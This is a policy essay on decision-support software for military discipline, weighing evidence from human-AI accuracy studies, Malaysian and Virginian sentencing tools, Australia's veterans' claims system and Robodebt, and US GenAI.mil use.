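Identifying an aircraft resembles finding the rule that applies to an incident, which is one part of a commander's work. Suppose software names the policy provision that governs an incident, and an officer confirms or replaces it. Whether the officer's check helps depends on three numbers: how often the tool is right (p), how often the officer corrects its wrong answers (c), and how often the officer wrongly overturns its right ones (w).

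Joint accuracy = p × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × c

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 incidents and is right about 900 of them. If the officer reviewing its answers wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 right ones, 855 remain. If the officer also corrects 30% of the 100 wrong ones, the total rises to 885, or 88.5%, which is still worse than the tool's 90% alone. The officer introduces more errors (45) than they correct (30) because the tool gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

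The officer improves on the tool only if c ÷ w is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). If the tool is 90% accurate, the officer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. In the next table, the officer's behaviour stays the same and the tool changes.

| Tool alone | Tool plus officer (c = 30%, w = 5%) | Highest w at which the officer does no net harm (c = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
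| 80% | 82% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 91.8% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 94.4% | 0.3% |

A reviewer who improves the results of a mediocre tool can therefore worsen those of a good one. The officer's behaviour is also likely to change as the tool improves. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Officers may overturn fewer of a better tool's correct answers, but they may also catch fewer of its remaining mistakes.

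This does not justify removing the officer, even if the law does not require a person to decide. If officers working alone choose the right provision 80% of the time, the 88.5% they achieve with the tool is a large improvement. The errors may also differ in seriousness, since an unwarranted termination notice does more harm than a citation of the wrong paragraph on extra duties. In the example, the officer removes 30 of the tool's errors and adds 45 new ones, so the check is worth having if the errors removed are, on average, more than one and a half times as harmful as those added.

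Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found the same pattern across many tasks: on average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment using logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. A language model's help improved people's accuracy by 10%, but when the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, people who received it did 4% worse than the model alone.

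### A checkable task in which people helped

This pattern does not always occur. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool on a task much like checking a disciplinary file. When a company sues over a debt it bought and the defendant does not respond, a Californian court can give judgment to the company only if the papers meet a list of legal requirements. The tool, built on the older language model GPT-4.1, marked each requirement as satisfied or not and linked its answer to quotations and tables in the file.

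The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the tool. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three trained annotators. Students with the tool answered correctly about 4.9 percentage points more often than those without it and spent 26% less time on each requirement.

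| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 98% | 99% |
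| Judgment requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |

For six of the seven requirements, students using the tool did at least as well as the tool alone. On the date of last payment, their good corrections outnumbered their bad ones by about two per 100 cases. On the remaining requirement, bad corrections outnumbered good ones by about three per 100. These differences are small, and the significance tests compared students with and without the tool but did not compare students using the tool against the tool alone.

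The nature of the task probably explains much of the tool's success. Worledge and colleagues note that it saved the most time where finding a fact took longer than confirming it. A student might have to search 55 pages for a payment date, but can check a highlighted one in seconds. An officer could confirm the length of an absence in the same way if the program linked to the line in the guardroom log, but there is no line it could link to that would prove a private is "immature".

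Accuracy can also stay the same while the kind of error changes. On the requirement that the judgment match the complaint, accuracy was 90% with or without the tool. But the published rates imply that students caught about 18 of 19 defective cases with the tool and 11 without it, and wrongly rejected about 20 sound cases with it and 14 without it. On two other requirements, they seem to have missed one or two more defects with the tool, too few to distinguish automation bias from chance. In a termination case, a force would need to know which of these errors had increased as well as the total.

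### Officials and judges who draft with language models

Language models more often help with drafting, which has no single right answer to check. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied eight officials in Colorado who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official writes follow-up questions to one or both. A small language model, fine-tuned on past claims, suggested topics and drafted questions. The officials worked with and without it in alternating weeks and produced 788 drafts from old cases.

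All eight officials found the tool useful, but it saved only four seconds per draft on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers who did not know how each draft had been produced showed no overall preference for those written with the tool. Officials used the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely only 1% of the time. Reviewers preferred the officials' edited drafts to the model's originals. The model's drafts contained no planted errors, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the officials would have caught.

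There was weak evidence that the tool made the quality of drafts more consistent. Two officials said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool but just as good with it. This would matter to a force that wants to help its least experienced adjutants, but the evidence comes from two people whom the researchers singled out by their answers to a survey after using the tool.

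The trial also shows how easily a force could misjudge the software's effect. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions that officials had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. But they also preferred the questions that officials in the trial wrote without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These officials apparently did better work because they were taking part in a trial, had more time or were unusually good at the job. If a force compared this year's software-assisted notices with last year's, it might credit the software for an improvement that came from the extra attention.

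In the largest experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a language model linked to Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course. A district with median exposure to judges who had both the tool and its training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% more than the average district. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments did not decline.

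These results are encouraging about workload but provide little evidence about how well judges check JudgeGPT's output, because nobody measured how often it was wrong or how often judges noticed. Appeals are an indirect measure of errors, since a litigant may not recognise a legal error or be able to afford to challenge it. A junior soldier fined two days' pay has even less reason to appeal.

### Ways to improve the check

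A force could ask officers to decide before they see the advice. In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered first and could then switch. But no group saw the advice at the start, so the results cannot show whether answering first protected anyone from bad advice. The method should at least show what the advice changed. It could also make officers more stubborn, particularly if their first answer goes on the record. A trial would need to count both the good and the bad changes that the method prevents.

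The evidence for showing people the reasons behind a recommendation is discouraging unless those reasons help them check it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2021 study in which people were no more accurate with a model's predictions and explanations than with the predictions alone. It also warns that a language model can write persuasively whether or not its answer is likely to be right. Worledge and colleagues cite work in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes, so they gave students quoted evidence from the file instead. Their results are consistent with this approach but do not isolate the effect of the quotations, because no students received recommendations without them.

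Information about uncertainty has helped more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* also cites a 2024 study in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. The cadets clearly paid attention to such signals, switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. But the experimenters chose right and wrong advice at random, whatever the label, so relying on the label could not have made the cadets more accurate. A confidence figure is useful only if the tool is right about 90% of the time when it displays "90%". A force would have to check this on military cases.

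A more selective design shows advice only where it helps. Using the Dane County data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that commissioners should see the risk score only in extreme cases, with high scores on every measure. This rule would have cut errors by just one percentage point.

Training has the best support, from a randomised comparison that measured how judges used the tool, not how many errors they caught. In Pakistan, judges with specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as those with only the general course. They used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where checking is harder and invented answers are more likely. It may be easier to teach officers which tasks to give a tool than to teach them to spot every mistake.

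People also need to find out when they were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to Vaccaro and colleagues, suggests that combinations of people and AI may have done badly partly because of how researchers study them. Seeing the correct answer after each case helps people judge the advice and their own ability. Commanders rarely get such feedback in disciplinary work, because they handle few cases and legal review may come weeks later. Practice files with agreed answers could provide it before an officer uses the tool in a real case.

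None of these experiments tested a second reviewer, but the earlier arithmetic implies that the design of a second review affects accuracy. If another officer with the same habits reviewed all 1,000 answers after the first, accuracy would fall again, from 88.5% to 87.5%, because this officer would also introduce more errors than they corrected.

If a lawyer sees only the 75 cases in which the first officer disagreed with the tool, and picks the right side 90% of the time, the lawyer settles 67.5 of them correctly on average. That brings the total to 922.5, or 92.3%, which is better than the tool alone and requires legal review of fewer than one file in 13. This review misses the 70 errors that the officer accepted, so the lawyer should also check a random sample of the cases in which the officer and the tool agreed.

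### How far the results apply to a commander

The findings about checkable rules should carry over best, because an officer can look up whether a provision covers a five-hour absence. But the students had an explicit checklist, recent training and up to ten minutes per case, while Worledge and colleagues estimate that court staff may have as little as four. An adjutant handling a notice between other duties could be more tempted to accept the tool's answer, though the time saved would also be more valuable.

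The results apply less well to the choice of punishment, because there is no agreed right answer to test against. An experiment could measure how far officers shift their fines towards a recommendation and whether those fines become more alike, but not whether the fines are better.

A commander also knows the accused, which could make overriding the tool more accurate or less. The Utah judges had only the file, so they and the tool had similar information. A company commander may know that a corporal's childcare fell through and may be right to reject advice that ignores it, but may also reject advice because of a long-standing dislike of the corporal. Counting how often officers disagree with the software would not distinguish these overrides, so a researcher would have to ask for reasons and compare them with judgments by officers who have never met the corporal.

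The largest gap between these experiments and military practice is hierarchy. The volunteers could ignore the adviser without consequences, and judges are professionally used to deciding independently. A commander answers to a superior who may have endorsed the software and may ask why an officer departed from it. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, which would be the organisation's fault rather than an error of individual judgment. Even a sensible rule requiring officers to explain every override could lead them to rely on the algorithm too much, because accepting its advice would be less work and less risky.

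A military trial could measure this pressure directly. Researchers could give officers realistic files, plant errors in the tool's answers, and tell a random half of the officers that their superior will see every override. If those officers correct fewer errors than the rest, the reporting rule is weakening the check. Researchers would have to plant the errors because a tool that is 95% accurate would make only about ten in 200 files. They should plant few, because officers who keep finding mistakes will probably check more carefully than they would with the real tool.

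## What happened where courts and agencies used such tools

The trials in Wisconsin, Utah and Pakistan assigned tools at random, so researchers could attribute later differences to the tools. Most courts and agencies adopt a tool without such a trial. Their experience covers far more years than the experiments and includes harm that no researcher could ethically cause. But the software's effects are harder to isolate, because laws, staff and caseloads often changed at the same time.

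### Malaysia's sentencing tool

Malaysian courts use software that recommends a punishment from past cases, the closest civilian equivalent to such a tool in military justice. The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems for Sabah and Sarawak, the country's two states on Borneo. *Sabah Court Passed Four Sentences With AI Assistance* (Chee, 2020) reports that the software based its recommendations on cases from 2014 to 2019 in the courts' database. At first it covered only drug possession and rape, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020).

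Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun first used the tool on 19 February 2020 in Kota Kinabalu, consulting its recommendations before sentencing two defendants who had pleaded guilty. SoyaCincau (2020) reported that the magistrate kept the final say and that the courts wanted more consistent sentences. According to The Star's *Coded justice* (2020), a lawyer immediately objected that using the tool violated the federal constitution.

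Another defence lawyer, Hamid Ismail, whose client had been sentenced with the tool's help, was uneasy that courts were using it before lawyers, judges and the public understood it, according to The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022). He also argued that software cannot weigh mitigating factors or use discretion, as judges do. A critic quoted by the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2022) said that sentences change with public opinion, which makes old cases a less reliable guide.

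The company removed race from the model to reduce bias. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, studied the tool in 2020. MalaysiaNow (2022) reported that the institute considered such measures valuable but insufficient, and thought five years of data "somewhat limited". According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), judges enter the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, plus the quantity of any drugs. Occupation and marital status could act as proxies for race, which supports the institute's view that such measures are insufficient.

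The institute also found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases it analysed. This figure suggests that judges did not simply obey the tool, but it does not measure the tool's influence. A judge who would have imposed 14 months might see a recommendation of 10 and settle on 12. That judge has not followed the recommendation, but it has still shortened the sentence by two months. Another judge might impose the recommended 10 months but would have chosen 10 anyway. To measure the tool's influence, the institute would have needed to know what each judge would have done without it.

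The Blavatnik School describes three cases that show the recommendation beside the result.

| Case | Offence | Recommendation | Sentence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Denis* (2020) | Possessing 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | High Court reduced it without explanation |
| *Adrian Kheung Peng Yin* (2021) | Causing hurt | Fine of 800–1,000 ringgit | Fine of 1,800 ringgit | — |
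| *Sukerdi bin Damit* (2025) | Possessing 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | High Court upheld it |

In *Denis*, the magistrate imposed a heavier sentence than the tool recommended, in order to deter other offenders. The tool recommended the same sentence in the two drug cases, although one involved seven times as much methamphetamine. Differences in the defendants' records could explain this, but a defence lawyer could not know without seeing how the tool had treated each factor.

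Sukerdi argued on appeal that the 10 months the tool had recommended was excessive. The High Court rejected the argument because the magistrate had applied the right sentencing principles and considered everything relevant. The court therefore reviewed the magistrate's reasoning and did not examine how the program had reached its figure. An officer reviewing a commander's punishment could do the same, but only if the commander had recorded their own reasons.

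The tool is still in use. In July 2021 the judiciary announced its phased introduction in the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia, and *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (University of Sydney, 2025) described the rollout as still under way. The tool's recommendations there draw on sentences from Sabah and Sarawak, so it could make peninsular courts more consistent by having them follow sentencing patterns from two other states. By July 2026 Malaysia had no rules specifically on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory AI training for judges, and the Blavatnik School knew of only a limited number of cases in which judges had used the tool.

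Showing that the tool made sentencing more consistent would require comparing how much sentences for similar offences varied before and after its introduction. The share of recommendations that judges follow does not measure this. It also cannot predict how often commanders would follow recommendations, because Malaysian magistrates sentence people regularly, while a commander may punish only a few people a year.

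### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts have kept much better records. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders, which meant it would need more prison space. The legislature therefore asked a new sentencing commission to identify the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders bound for prison or jail, so that judges could give them alternative punishments. *Assessing Risk* says the purpose was to avert a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. The tool thus began as a way to save prison space, although such scores are often adopted partly for consistency.

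The tool is a checklist that a prosecutor or probation officer fills in after conviction. Points depend on the offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. In the version that Virginia introduced statewide in July 2002, being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult. If the total fell below a cut-off, the cover sheet showed a ticked box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which meant probation or a shorter term in jail. The judge could ignore the recommendation and did not have to explain a sentence within the ordinary guidelines.

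Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used two comparisons to find out what the score changed. The first compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it. The two groups were much alike, but only those below it had the recommendation box ticked, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those just above the cut-off received sentences about a quarter (1.75 months) longer. In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that this group was also six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison.

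That comparison shows that judges paid attention to the box, but not whether the policy worked overall. For this, the researchers compared people who were eligible for a score with people who were not, before and after July 2002:

Effect = (change among eligible offenders) − (change among ineligible offenders)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected everyone, such as a general move towards harsher sentences. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The table gives Stevenson and Doleac's estimates from 64,594 cases, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors.

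| Outcome | Estimated effect of the score | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 percentage point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Length of sentence | +4% | −0.3% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 percentage points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

None of these effects is clearly different from zero. Before the change, 19% of eligible offenders were reconvicted within three years. Given that rate, the ranges largely rule out a useful fall in reoffending. The state had also hoped to send fewer people to prison, but there is no sign that it did.

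The two comparisons are compatible because judges reacted to a missing tick as well as to a tick. The earlier version estimates that sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The tool was meant only to make sentences more lenient, but it also made some harsher. A military tool that marked some soldiers as suitable for a warning could similarly lead to harsher penalties for those it left unmarked.

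The result was disappointing partly because the score predicted reoffending poorly. When comparing a randomly chosen person who reoffended with one who did not, the reoffender had the higher score about 58% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers built a more complex machine-learning model that used more information, including race, but it reached only 59%. More sophisticated software would not have solved the problem, because these records contain little that helps predict which low-level offenders will reoffend. Disciplinary records for minor military offences may well have the same limitation.

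### How Virginia's judges departed from the score

Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. They also gave alternatives to 16% of the people whose scores were too high for a recommendation. These departures followed a pattern, which the next table shows by comparing people who had the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

| Characteristic | Difference in sentence length |
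|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 12% longer |

The leniency towards young people was deliberate, or at least in keeping with a long tradition. Courts usually blame people less for crimes they commit when young, even though youth raises the score's estimate of their risk of reoffending. Judges who rejected the score were therefore also considering what the person deserved, not just predicting badly. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have mistaken some of this leniency for error and so exaggerated what algorithms could achieve.

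The conflict would be sharper in an armed force. Most privates are under 30, so a checklist like Virginia's would add 13 points to nearly all their scores. A commander who followed it would punish recruits more heavily than older soldiers for the same conduct, although White's list of sentencing factors includes age and maturity partly so that younger soldiers can receive lighter punishment.

Judges' departures from the tool also widened a racial gap that the scores had already helped to create, because Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence, even though race was not an input. Earlier imprisonment, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to this difference. This supports the worry about Malaysia's tool, which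 also uses criminal record, occupation and marital status.

Across the state, there was no clear evidence that the score changed racial disparities in sentencing, but the data could not rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew among the judges who responded most to the score. An armed force that looked only at its overall average could miss a similar increase in the units that relied most on a tool.

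The published study concludes that strict adherence to the tool, with no discretion for judges, would have put fewer people in jail but given young people longer sentences. In the earlier version's simulation of full compliance, the chance of jail or prison for people under 23 rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The effect on jailing depends heavily on how adherence is defined. The researchers had to assume a sentence for people whom the tool classed as low risk but whom the guidelines would have sent to prison, and for people it did not class as low risk. Depending on the simulation, the chance of jail or prison fell by as much as 19 points or rose by five.

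A second study of Virginia reached a more favourable conclusion. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research led by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and theft convictions. A recommendation for an alternative sentence made offenders more likely to avoid jail, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for theft. Black offenders were again less likely than similar white offenders to receive an alternative sentence. These results are consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges responded to the ticked box.

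Ho's claim that following the tool reduces reoffending is weaker. About 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted the recommendation, compared with 26% when the judge jailed them against the recommendation. But judges chose whom to jail, and if they jailed people who showed signs of danger that the checklist missed, that group would have reoffended more often even if jail had no effect. Stevenson and Doleac avoided much of this problem by comparing people on either side of the cut-off, and found that imprisonment reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

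Virginia also scored people convicted of rape or sexual assault. This tool could only make the recommended sentencing range harsher, by raising its upper limit by 50%, 100% or 300% for higher scores. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall after Virginia introduced it in 2001. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the scores gave judges political cover. Several judges told them that leniency felt safer when they could point to a low score if the person later reoffended. The researchers couldn't test this explanation directly. Commanders have a similar incentive. A commander who wants to keep a sergeant after a drunken fight may find the decision easier to defend to a superior if the program displays no warning.

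Stevenson and Doleac's earlier version reports that judges seemed to use the score less over time. A force that evaluated a tool in its first year could therefore overestimate its lasting effect. Virginia also changed the tool, raising the cut-off in 2004 and later revising the checklist. *Judging Risk* reports that 46% of those assessed in 2016 scored as low risk, compared with the original target of 25%. A "low risk" label therefore reflected policy choices as much as the person assessed.

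The Virginia results come from cases involving serious crimes, most of which ended in guilty pleas. Lawyers could see the score while they negotiated, and they exercised some of the discretion that appears to be the judges'. A commander imposing extra duties doesn't negotiate a plea and usually faces no opposing lawyer, so the 44% compliance rate has no direct military equivalent.

### The veterans' claims system

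Administrative agencies more often use rules engines. One of the earliest large examples in Australia came from the Department of Veterans' Affairs, which pays compensation for injuries and deaths caused by military service. White cites this system's productivity gains in support of software for commanders, and its supporters credit it with guiding staff through more than 2,000 pages of legislation.

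*CCPS* (Burgess, Cremen and colleagues, 1994) describes in detail a 1992 report by the Auditor-General that criticised the department's inconsistent decisions and weak central guidance. Acceptance rates across six offices ranged from 55% to 68% for disability claims and from 42% to 63% for claims about deaths, and differences in population or location could not explain this. Veterans appealed against more than 30% of decisions, and about 40% of those decisions changed, which is roughly one original decision in eight. A claim passed through at least nine stages, and nobody was responsible for it from start to finish.

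Burgess and colleagues worked for SoftLaw, the company that the department hired to build a solution. First, the department wrote explicit policies for 130 common medical conditions, listing every way in which service could have caused each one. SoftLaw then turned the policies into if-then rules. For hepatitis B caused by an organ transplant, for example, the program asks an official:

1. Did the veteran have a transplant before the hepatitis began?
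2. Was the organ inadequately screened?
3. Did military service cause the illness or injury that made the transplant necessary?

If every answer is yes, the official can accept the claim on that ground. If not, the program moves to other possible grounds. Some of these involve other medical conditions. For example, gallstones can cause pancreatitis, and cirrhosis can cause gallstones, so an official considering pancreatitis may have to find out whether service caused the veteran's cirrhosis. The program works out these chains, selects questionnaires for the veteran or doctor, and drafts a letter with reasons for the decision.

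The rules are designed to favour the veteran. An official can accept a claim as soon as one ground succeeds, but cannot reject it until every ground has failed. A military version for sanctions could similarly let an officer close a case at any point, but require the officer to consider every excuse and lesser measure in the policy before issuing a termination notice.

One result especially relevant to commanders came before the software was ready, when the department gave staff the new policies on paper to apply by hand. According to Burgess and colleagues, the differences between offices then grew. Detailed rules can apparently create inconsistency if people have to work through long chains of conditions from memory. This is the best argument in the civilian record for a rules engine over a longer manual, but it comes from the software's developer, which had an interest in showing that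 paper was not enough. A convincing follow-up would repeat the comparison once the offices had the software.

Burgess and colleagues also claim savings of millions of dollars. The 1992 audit confirms the problems before the system but was too early to confirm the gains. In 2018 the Australian National Audit Office found that the department completed most rehabilitation and compensation claims within its time targets, but that inefficient handling made a minority take excessively long. This later audit does not settle the matter either, because by then the department had different services and had been through more than two decades of legal and technical changes. White's productivity figures therefore suggest what such a system might save, but are too weak to predict savings for a unit's adjutant.

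Saving a lot of time at one step may not shorten the whole process. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims* describes a newer tool that extracts medical details from veterans' documents. The backlog shows that finding the right rule was not the department's only delay, but it does not show that the old rules engine failed, since the number of claims can grow faster than staff can process them. A commander may similarly spend more time gathering statements about a fight than looking up the policy.

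The department has also moved from guidance towards automatic decisions. GovLawTech's *Decision Ready Processing* describes a later service that applies rules to medical and service records for 40 conditions, which account for about 77% of initial claims. An online system can approve a claim automatically or send it to an official with a recommendation. Mistaken approvals cost public money but take nothing from the veteran, whereas a mistaken automatic reprimand would punish a service member unfairly.

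### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, ran an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. It told hundreds of thousands of people that they had received too much in benefits and had to repay the excess. Many of the debts did not exist. The software's central calculation was a simple average, and it did not use machine learning.

Centrelink paid benefits according to what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office held annual figures from employers. The program compared the two and asked people to explain any mismatch, sometimes from years earlier. If someone did not reply or could not supply the payslips, the program averaged the employer's figure over the period of work the employer had reported, often the whole year, and recalculated the benefits as if the person had earned that average every fortnight.

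In a simplified example of the error, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives the full benefit for 13 fortnights. Her annual income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| During her 13 fortnights without work | Actual | After averaging |
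|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Total benefit due | $6,500 | $650 |

The program would calculate a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. Anyone who had reported their earnings honestly and received the right amount owed nothing, so any error from averaging would be against them. Averaging would have been reliable for people with steady incomes, but people who claim benefits often have irregular work.

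The scheme raised the number of reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, largely because staff no longer had to obtain payroll records from employers. It was also consistent in the narrow sense that it applied the same formula to everyone. But the law required evidence of what a person had earned in each fortnight. The formula used an average, which did not provide that evidence, so it was unlawful even when the program calculated it accurately.

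Oversight did not stop the scheme for years. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of a review tribunal found in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings to the level of the tribunal that published its decisions, so each ruling helped only one person. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also examined the scheme, but a royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

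The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was invalid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. The royal commission, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard evidence linking it to suicides. Its work prompted proposals for legal reform.

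Both Australian systems applied written rules, but their designers made opposite choices about missing information and about who had to do the work.

| Feature | Veterans' claims system | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| What started a case | A veteran's claim | A mismatch between two databases |
| If a fact was missing | Staff asked the veteran or doctor | The program substituted an average |
| Easiest outcome to reach | Acceptance | A debt |
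| Person's role before the outcome | An official worked through the grounds | Often no official checked the evidence |
| Who had to disprove the default | The department | The person accused of owing money |

Robodebt also shows how software changes the pattern of errors. Suppose 200 commanders each handle five cases under a new rule, and each commander has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, ten commanders will make the mistake, affecting 50 people. If all 200 use one program, and its developer has the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, the average is still 50 people. But there is now a 95% chance that nobody is affected and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are. A shared program therefore needs much more testing than any one commander's judgment, and someone must be able to switch it off for everyone when a single case reveals that it misapplies the rule.

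A mistake shared across many cases should be easier to find, since everyone affected has the same complaint. Robodebt's victims complained, and some won, but the agency treated their cases separately. A pattern could be even harder to see in military discipline, because the penalties are often small, members may fear annoying a superior, and commanders handle cases in separate units. Reviewers would need to compare successful challenges across the force and have the power to reopen every decision that relied on the same rule.

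Robodebt's treatment of people who didn't reply has a close military parallel in the notice to show cause. If a program fills a gap in the file with an assumption, and the member misses the deadline to reply because of illness, a deployment or poor advice, the assumption could become the basis for ending the member's career. Robodebt is not evidence of how often a military tool would fail, and a commander who knows the member may notice the kind of absurd result that a distant agency missed. Still, the program should show that evidence is missing and require an officer to find it before anyone decides.

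## What armed forces now use for discipline and personnel paperwork

Since 2020, Malaysian magistrates have had software that recommends sentences, but there is no public record of an armed force giving its commanders anything similar. Such a tool could easily exist without a public record, since a unit might build one without announcing it. In early 2026, DefenseScoop also found the US Defense Department "broadly unforthcoming" about how people actually use its main AI platform.

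American forces use software that can influence a disciplinary case before anyone chooses a punishment. Service members have general access to language models, some leaders use them to draft personnel documents, and the Army is introducing tools that sort and summarise files.

### General access through GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models on its unclassified network. The first model was a government version of Google's Gemini (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to use AI "every single day" (Lopez, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, 2025). Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini at the end of August 2026.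 The department lists administration among the uses it expects for ChatGPT.

GenAI.mil grew quickly, but the published user counts conflict. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than a million users after two months. In September 2026 a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, about 500,000 of them almost daily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than that all-time total. The 1.7 million was probably out of date, because *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number in early July. None of the counts shows how many people used the platform for disciplinary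 work.

In January 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* allowed people to enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, into the generative AI tool it covers. It barred personally identifiable information, protected health information and anything classified. Under that rule, a commander could ask about the regulations on missed guard duty but could not upload a named corporal's file.

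The rule may have changed since then. Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* describes a newer authorisation, supplied to the site on 29 November 2026, that permits 36 categories of personal information, including names, military records, law enforcement information, race and marital status. Semper Admin is a reference site for Marine Corps administration, and its *Disclaimer* states that the site is private and unofficial, so a commander should confirm the change with an official source before uploading anyone's file.

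If the change is real, a commander could give a language model most of a disciplinary file, but not all of it. The new list permits "medical information" but still bars medical records and mental health information. Suppose a sergeant facing separation attributes an outburst to diagnosed post-traumatic stress. A commander who obeys the privacy rule must leave out the diagnosis, so the model will draft a notice as if the outburst had no explanation. The commander would then have to add the diagnosis by hand and reconsider the whole draft.

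The unofficial guidance is also inconsistent. Semper Admin's *Practical SI Use for Marines* repeats that names and social security numbers are allowed, then advises Marines to remove personal details. Two clerks relying on it could handle the same file differently.

The Marine Corps order makes users responsible for verifying the output and accountable for whatever they produce with it. It also requires any command that wants to develop or buy a separate generative AI system to get approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information, a senior general. That should make it harder for a unit to acquire a tool for deciding punishments. But the order has no specific rule on discipline, and a commander could still ask GenAI.mil how many days' restriction to give.

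### Drafting counselling statements and evaluations

Leaders across the armed forces already use language models for counselling statements, evaluations and awards, according to Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, in *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). A counselling statement is a leader's written record of a subordinate's shortcoming and how to correct it. Burke's evidence is "a quick Google search", which can show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

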